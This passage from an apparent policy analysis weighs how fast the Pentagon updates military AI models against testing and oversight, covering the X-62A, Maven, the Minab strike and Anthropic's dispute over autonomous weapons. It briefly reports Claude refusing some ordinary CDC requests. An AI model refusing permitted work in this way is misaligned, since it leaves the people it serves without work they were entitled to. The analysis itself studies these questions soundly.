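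The paper does not specify how much evidence an overnight version needs. It says that "new approaches need to be invented" and that the approving authorities should help formalise the trade-off between mission aims and the safety of the system and its users. It predicts that runtime assurance will replace some of the testing now done before release. In the camouflage example, though, a monitor that keeps the aircraft from crashing would not reveal that the detector had missed a battery.

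### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best public example of rapid updating under strict limits is the X-62A, an F-16 the US Air Force rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, several teams trained piloting software in simulation, partly by reinforcement learning, then loaded it into the aircraft.

The first flights took place in December 2022. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. These began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with head-on passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

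DARPA and the Air Force reported in April 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Human safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, but according to DARPA they never had to do so during the dogfights. The aircraft would also disengage the experimental controls if the software exceeded the aircraft's own limits.

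These flights show that a team can revise flight-critical software many times in less than a year and fly each revision without an accident. They are weak evidence about how often the software would fail without its safeguards. Even 21 flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight, and that calculation assumes every version was equally likely to fail. Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much a learned pilot has changed, because retraining can alter every parameter in a network without changing a line of the program that runs it.

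DARPA has not said which side won the dogfights, so the public evidence on safety is better than the evidence on task performance. The weapons were simulated, and the opposing pilot followed agreed rules about altitude and separation. A combat drone would have no safety pilot, and its enemy would not have agreed to such rules.

Engineers revised the X-62A's machine-learning pilots on the ground, and crews flew fixed versions that did not learn in flight. Civil aviation authorities also prefer updates in fixed versions, but the X-62A's versions came days or weeks apart instead of months or years. The team could move that quickly because the aircraft's limits and the safety pilots stayed in place when the software changed.

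### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon now wants much faster model updates across its organisation. In a strategy memo dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered its AI office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Being able to meet this deadline is to be a primary criterion in future model purchases. According to the memo, moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

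Some of these models will do office work, but the memo also calls for agents that support battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another project aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

The memo requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Those might include the retesting rule in Directive 3000.09, which is the department's own policy, but the memo does not mention the directive. Congress has separately required the department to report changes to the directive.

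The department will judge its leading AI projects partly by how fast they deploy and update, and will base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Speed and usage do not measure reliability, and mission impact might not reveal a rare but serious fault until it causes a failure.

The 30-day order also conflicts with how long approval takes. Courtney reports all three services he studied routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need a separate authorisation for each setting, such as a cloud system at a base and a disconnected device in the field. Courtney argues the board can remove such delays only case by case. He recommends a standing certification route with different levels of assurance, so that one service can accept another's work.

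Faster authorisation would not by itself provide evidence that a model works, because such authorisations mainly concern security. Testers would need about 100 failure-free tasks a day for 30 days to show, by the rule of three, that a new model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, and they would need the same number again for the next model. Reusing one well-maintained set of tasks across many models would make such testing manageable for routine work, but it would not provide realistic examples of an enemy's next tactic.

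Some requirements are outside the board's authority. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 called for a team to be in place by June 2026 to develop a department-wide way of assessing models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney criticises the act and the memo for giving the services no guidance on how to meet both sets of demands at once.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, also requires rapid adoption but puts more emphasis on assurance. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and robust, and its definition of robustness includes conditions outside the intended ones.

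The same memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The main purpose is to keep suppliers from cutting off or weakening a system in wartime, but the rule also helps ensure that test results apply to the system in use. Otherwise, a supplier that runs a model on its own computers could replace it overnight, leaving soldiers with a version that nobody in the government had tested.

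The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. An update could strengthen or weaken the 2023 edition's retesting rules. It could also change which systems those rules cover by revising the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating but not replacing.

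Congress and the Pentagon are still working on the wider arrangements. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders issued deadlines for setting it up at the start of December.

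### Fewer people to check more changes

Frequent updates need more testing, but the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It oversees realistic trials of major weapons before the services field them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut in its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the cut.

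| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts, mostly in cyber and space, but still has only about half as many as before. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. The reorganisation also closed the unit for emerging technologies and ended the office's contractor support. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon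 programmes.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years in which it ranged from 237 to 266. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even so, there are now almost four programmes per post, up from three. The office's staff told GAO that they now cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that they lack expertise in electronic warfare.

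Oversight is thinnest for the weapons that change fastest. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. GAO concluded that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report a case in which this had happened.

Armed forces can test more often without repeating one large trial each time. In one review, GAO also recommended that Pentagon policy require testers to take part from the start and to test in repeated rounds, using digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Repeated testing would suit systems that change often, but it requires a steady supply of testers.

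The division of the Pentagon's AI office that is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, audited how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. It found that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time.

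Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises other findings from the audit. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The AI office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage, and the department agreed with both recommendations.

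The services and agencies do most of the daily work, so three people at the centre do not have to check 378 systems themselves. But GAO's survey of ten parts of the department, each reporting on one use of AI, found gaps there as well. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the ten were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. In one response, the Air Force said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Ten cases cannot represent all 378, but a lack of monitoring is especially serious in a frequently updated system, because users would need monitoring to learn that an update had made it worse.

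In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, one of the AI office's acting leaders, instead describes the office's move into the Pentagon's research and engineering organisation as an opportunity to work much more quickly. Both accounts can be right, since an office can deliver models faster while checking them less.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Pentagon's Maven system shows what can be at stake when military AI works at high speed, though the causes of its best-known possible failure are still disputed. It began in 2017 as a project to find objects in images and video and direct analysts to unusual activity. The software company Palantir now supplies the system, which also helps commanders manage targets.

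The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours of work, which 14 people working around the clock could finish in a day. The pace alone therefore does not show that people skipped the checks. Whether they did depends on how many people were checking and how much they had checked before the war.

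Even a very accurate list of 1,000 targets will probably contain an error. If each entry has a 99.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is 63%.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, so these causes remain unconfirmed.

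Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

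The three reported causes would call for different remedies. If the target list listed the building under a former use, the fault was in the data, and a newer model would not have corrected it without newer information. If officers ignored warnings, the fault was in how the organisation handled them. Relying too much on AI would be automation bias, and a more accurate model could make that worse by giving people fewer reasons to check its output.

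No public evidence shows that a model mistook the school for a military building. But a fault in the data does not rule out a problem with the software. A system that passes on an old entry without showing how old the entry is may be working as specified, and would then be reliable but unsafe.

Both the Pentagon's policy and Amodei's answer rely on human approval as a safeguard. Witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Directive 3000.09's duty to retest after a change does not clearly apply to software that only recommends targets to people, because the directive covers weapon systems and such software is not itself a weapon.

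To establish what happened at Minab, investigators would need the target entry and its date, the warnings that officers received, the name of whoever approved the strike, and the version of each model in use that day. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, it will have to save the old versions for investigators.

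## Competing views on how much reliability to require

The Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days depends on a judgement about how much evidence of reliability a system needs before anyone uses it. Other stakeholders judge differently. Some want a minimum standard, some would accept any system that does better than the people it replaces, and some think testing gets systems into use sooner. The most cautious would keep safety-critical systems frozen.

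### Speed first

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what their users and developers intend. The memo's section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

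The case for speed is strongest when a force already knows that the new version is better. In the earlier example of a city under missile attack, the new version was assumed to be better, so each month of testing let through ten missiles that it would have stopped. But an untested version might stop 90 missiles in 100 or only 70, and if it stops 70, each month of use lets through ten more than the old version would have.

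A supporter of speed can reply that thousands of soldiers using a system will find its faults faster than a laboratory will. That is true of frequent, obvious faults, such as garbled supply reports, but a rare mistake in a list of targets may not be discovered until after the strike. The harm caused by waiting also differs greatly between air defence and office work, so even a sound argument for speed doesn't justify the same 30-day deadline for both.

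### Anthropic's threshold for autonomous weapons

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has insisted on a minimum standard for one kind of use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

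In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for refusing two uses of Claude. He called domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that no improvement in Claude would remove. His main objection to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved was that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

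Amodei doesn't say what failure rate would be low enough. This is a weakness, because without a figure or a test the Pentagon can't know when a model has met the standard. The omission matters less for justifying a refusal today, since a system can be clearly too unreliable even if nobody has set an exact threshold.

The Pentagon responded mostly with an argument about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, under a law written to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

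Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also gave technical reasons. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company can't reach it or shut it down. Anthropic can change Claude only by training a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Any harmful drift would therefore have had to get through the Pentagon's own tests.

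The government later conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at an appeal hearing suggested that unpredictability could justify excluding Claude. One of them, Gregory Katsas, raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable". This unpredictability counted against Anthropic in court, but it also supports the company's view that such models should not be used in autonomous weapons.

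A better argument against Anthropic concerns dependence on a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the maker of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. In a mild civilian example from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and it needed Anthropic's help to fix this. Michael also says Anthropic told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction, which a commander under attack could hardly do.

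Anthropic replies that the two limits existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see or block the Pentagon's prompts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the limits had not, to the company's knowledge, affected any government mission. The district court accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The legal dispute is therefore about the penalty for declining.

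Two courts have ruled on the penalty, under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled that Hegseth's designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and set it aside. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

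On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Vincent reported that the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified work to other companies' models in September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

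Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. That question is not yet pressing in practice because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the more urgent issue is that machine learning is spreading into settings less bounded than those of earlier autonomous systems. Anthropic's threshold does not cover most of that spread. It allowed Claude to run inside Maven, where a person approves each strike.

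### Effects that an attacker can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, bases its threshold on existing law. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both duties depend on what the attacker expects before the attack, so someone who can't foresee roughly what a weapon will do can't carry out either. Since 2021 the Red Cross has therefore asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those designed to attack people.

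This standard is different from a maximum failure rate. A weapon could fail very rarely but in ways nobody can anticipate. Another might miss one time in ten but always land within 50 metres of its target, so a commander can avoid using it near houses.

Critics can object that soldiers and artillery are unpredictable too, and that the law requires reasonable judgement, not certainty. American policy is similar. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't mean a person must control the weapon manually. A person may decide where and when to release it, then let it operate alone.

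Supporters of the Red Cross's position can answer that a gunner has tables showing how far shells scatter, while nobody has such tables for a learned system outside its test conditions. The legal argument is therefore partly a demand for test evidence. Thorough tests could make a weapon's effects foreseeable enough within a narrow operating domain if its parameters stayed fixed after testing. If the weapon changed its own parameters in service, the commander would again have to guess at its effects.

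### Better than the person it replaces

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, sets out the best-known case for judging machines against people. Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly every scenario they modelled, and in the long run the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

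Early release saves lives because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while everyone waits for a better car. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a trillion miles of driving leads to about 10,900 deaths, and cars that were 10% safer would prevent about 1,090 of them.

Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, applies the same test to weapons. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said in July 2026, "let the AI do it". His reasons are that a machine never gets tired or afraid. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) also reports his conditions. The air force must test the AI to be confident that it really is better, and the AI must start out better than people at their best, which is a stricter standard than the RAND benchmark of an average driver.

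Part of Kendall's evidence is a flight he took in an F-16 that AI was flying against a human pilot. He told Defense One (2024) that the contest was roughly even and that the human pilot was "very good", with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. One flight is weak evidence about reliability, and it tested manoeuvring, not deciding whom to kill. Kendall's other example, a rifle range with pop-up targets, also leaves out the hard part, because there are no civilians on the range.

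Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a more relevant comparison. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. By Kendall's rule, Maven should not have been identifying targets alone at that time. AI has improved so much since then that the gap may have closed or reversed, but no newer figure is public. The comparison also leaves out the option of using the machine to help analysts. Even if it were less accurate than they are, it could search far more images than they have time for.

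The main difficulty with the human benchmark is showing that a system has met it. RAND's earlier report on test driving showed that no company could drive far enough before release to measure its cars' death rate precisely enough to show they were 10% safer than human drivers. Regulators can partly solve this problem by counting injuries, which are much more common, or by releasing a few cars first. In war, the benchmark itself is unknown, because nobody knows what share of human targeting decisions are wrong.

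### Testing as a way to get systems into use

Kane and Chaudhry deny that testing and speed conflict. They argue that if nobody has found out how a model fails, soldiers learn not to trust it, and "systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field". If they are right, a deadline that leaves no time for testing would get software installed quickly, but soldiers would not use it.

Some would give fast-changing models provisional security approval, because approval for military networks can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the approved version is often obsolete. They would keep capability evaluation strict, however. This evaluation tests whether the model does what its maker claims and how it fails, and they want independent testers to repeat it for every new version, with human analysts as the benchmark.

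The distinction is useful because the first kind of delay can be cut without reducing the evidence that a model works. The claim about soldiers has less support. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry also describe shortages of engineers, computing and data, which could explain the delay without any distrust. They give no figures on how often soldiers avoid untested systems.

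In two military cases, people relied heavily on a system whose failures they didn't understand. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted their equipment too much. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli military system, had marked about 37,000 Gazans as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers put the system's error rate at 10%, which would be about 3,700 people, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

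Kane and Chaudhry could answer that test results solve both problems by showing people when to rely on a machine and when not to. That is a good argument for testing, but part of the conflict remains. If people will trust an untested system anyway, testing it first delays its use, and the harm that testing prevents has to justify the delay.

### Keeping systems frozen

The precautionary position is that safety-critical systems should not change in use. The European aviation proposal, which excludes systems that learn in operation, comes closest to it. Supporters argue that test results apply to the version tested, and that if a system changes itself, nobody can say which results still apply. This argument doesn't depend on learning systems performing badly.

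Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The court objected that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reports. Old models can also be dangerous. At Perth Children's Hospital, the error of a frozen forecasting model was almost four times as large after five years as at the start.

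This objection is a good reason to update systems, and a precautionary approach allows updates. A military force can freeze each version while it is in use and replace it with another that has passed its tests. Waiting for tests does the most harm when conditions change faster than testers can work, as when an enemy camouflages its missile batteries overnight.

### A model of early use

A simple calculation helps to show what these positions disagree about. Suppose a system brings a benefit worth 10 points a month, a failure costs 100 points, and the probability of a failure in any month is q. Its developers want six more months for testing. Suppose also that the same improved version will arrive after those six months whether or not anyone uses the present one. Using the system in the meantime then gains, on average,

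6 × (10 − 100q) = 60 − 600q

| Monthly probability of failure (q) | Average gain from six months of early use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 54 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | −60 |

Early use is worthwhile only if q is below 0.1. If everyone accepts the figures of 10 and 100, the only remaining dispute is about q, which people can estimate by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 0.1 takes 29 months of operation without a failure, which five copies of the system could complete in six months.

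The limit changes if people now do the job and fail with probability h each month, because replacing them also avoids their failures. The gain becomes 60 + 600(h − q), so early use is worthwhile if the system's failure probability q is below h + 0.1. If people have a 5% chance of failing each month, a system with a 12% chance is still worth using because its other benefits outweigh the extra failures, although Kendall's rule would exclude it.

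Even if soldiers bypass untested systems, the point at which skipping the tests does more harm than good stays the same. If they use a system for only a fifth of its intended work, its benefits and failures both shrink to a fifth, so a gain of 30 from skipping the tests falls to 6 but doesn't become a loss.

Testing is worth much more if the system will stay in service for years. Suppose the system would run for five years with no improved version coming, and q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14. The average is 0.08, so early use is worthwhile. Suppose also that six months of tests would reveal the true value of q.

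| Plan | Average gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Use the system and never test it | 120 |
| Test for six months, then use it only if q is 0.02 | 216 |
| Use it during the tests, then keep it only if q is 0.02 | 228 |

Adding testing to a plan that starts early gains 108 points, compared with 12 for starting early in a plan that already includes testing. On these figures, an armed force can reasonably let people use a system before its tests are finished, but it loses a great deal by cancelling them. The third plan also requires the armed force to withdraw a system that people already depend on.

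### Where the model is too simple

Some harms, such as a war that begins with a false alarm, are irreversible, but the calculation treats a failure as a loss that later benefits can make up. If such a war counts as a loss of 100,000 points instead of 100, the limit on q falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, and showing that a system meets it takes about 30,000 months without a failure. That is too long for testing to settle the dispute, so people have to argue about backups and restrictions on what the system may do. Irreversible harm also strengthens the case for waiting, because a force that waits can still reverse its decision.

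Failures shared across a whole fleet can do more damage than independent failures with the same average rate. Suppose a force has 100 copies of an air defence system, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, about five fail each month and the rest can still defend the area. If they share one fault, all 100 fail together in about one month out of 20. The average number of failures is the same, but losing all 100 systems at once could easily do more than 100 times the damage of losing one. Suppose the fleet provides 1,000 points of benefit a month and losing one system does 100 points of damage. Independent failures then do about 500 points of damage a month, so the fleet is worth using. If losing all 100 at once does 300 times the damage of losing one, the expected damage from the shared fault is 1,500 points a month, which is more than the fleet's benefit.

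A shared fault also makes tests less informative. If five copies of a system all fail under the same conditions, running them side by side for six months provides six months of evidence, not 30. Six months without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the monthly chance of failure is below about 39%. Human errors are usually less closely linked than errors by copies of one model, so a model can outperform people on average and still be a worse choice for a whole fleet.

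The model also adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people. With q at 5%, a weapon might bring its own side 10 points a month and do an average of 5 points of harm to civilians near its targets. The total is positive even though the civilians are only harmed. The person at risk might sometimes accept the machine. Kendall, for example, thinks many Americans would rather have a robot than an armed police officer stop them in traffic, because the robot's makers can program it not to shoot. Civilians in a war zone have no such choice. The Red Cross's argument for protecting them does not depend on the total.

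A rival who also speeds up makes the calculation worse for both sides. Suppose the 10 points are purely an advantage over the rival, so they cancel out when both sides use their systems early. A side that waits while the other goes ahead loses 10 points. With q at 5%, one side's average result each month is:

| | Rival waits | Rival uses its system early |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 0 | −10 |
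| This side uses its system early | 5 | −5 |

Each side does better by going early whatever the other does, but if both go early, they both lose 5 points a month, when they would lose nothing if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is probably the best reason to take the concern about delay in the memo seriously. An agreement to test first would help both sides if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

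However, the rival doesn't make a less reliable system acceptable. In both columns, going early is better only if q is below 0.1, as before, so an armed force whose system fails more often than that harms itself by rushing. The dilemma is also weaker for purely defensive systems, since a city gains from stopping missiles whether or not the enemy can stop missiles too.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

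| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model fails at a given military task | Factual | Independent tests on realistic cases, repeated for each version |
| Whether AI now identifies targets better than analysts do | Factual | A repeat of the 2024 comparison, including analysts who use the AI |
| Whether soldiers avoid untested systems or trust them too much | Factual | Records of use, and trials at the speed of real operations |
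| How much a rival gains by moving first | Factual, but much of the evidence is secret | Intelligence, and results from exercises |
| How much risk to civilians a military advantage can justify | Values, within limits set by law | Political decisions |
| Whether the Pentagon may penalise a supplier for limiting lawful uses | Law | The appeal courts, or a new statute |
| How well an attacker must be able to foresee an autonomous weapon's effects | Law and values | Agreement between states, or national rules |

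Disagreements about values and about failure rates affect each other. A failure rate of 1% a month might satisfy Hegseth but not the Red Cross, and more testing would not resolve that disagreement. But people who seem to disagree about values are often assuming different failure rates. Amodei and Hegseth might still disagree about who should decide when a weapon is ready, but reliable test results would show how much it matters who decides.

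Congress could decide some of the legal questions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write Directive 3000.09 into law or restrict funding for particular uses, but reports that by April 2026 it had passed no law on the reliability of the AI models the Pentagon uses. Congress has done more about the factual questions, by authorising a protected environment for testing, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee AI. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although every deadline had passed.
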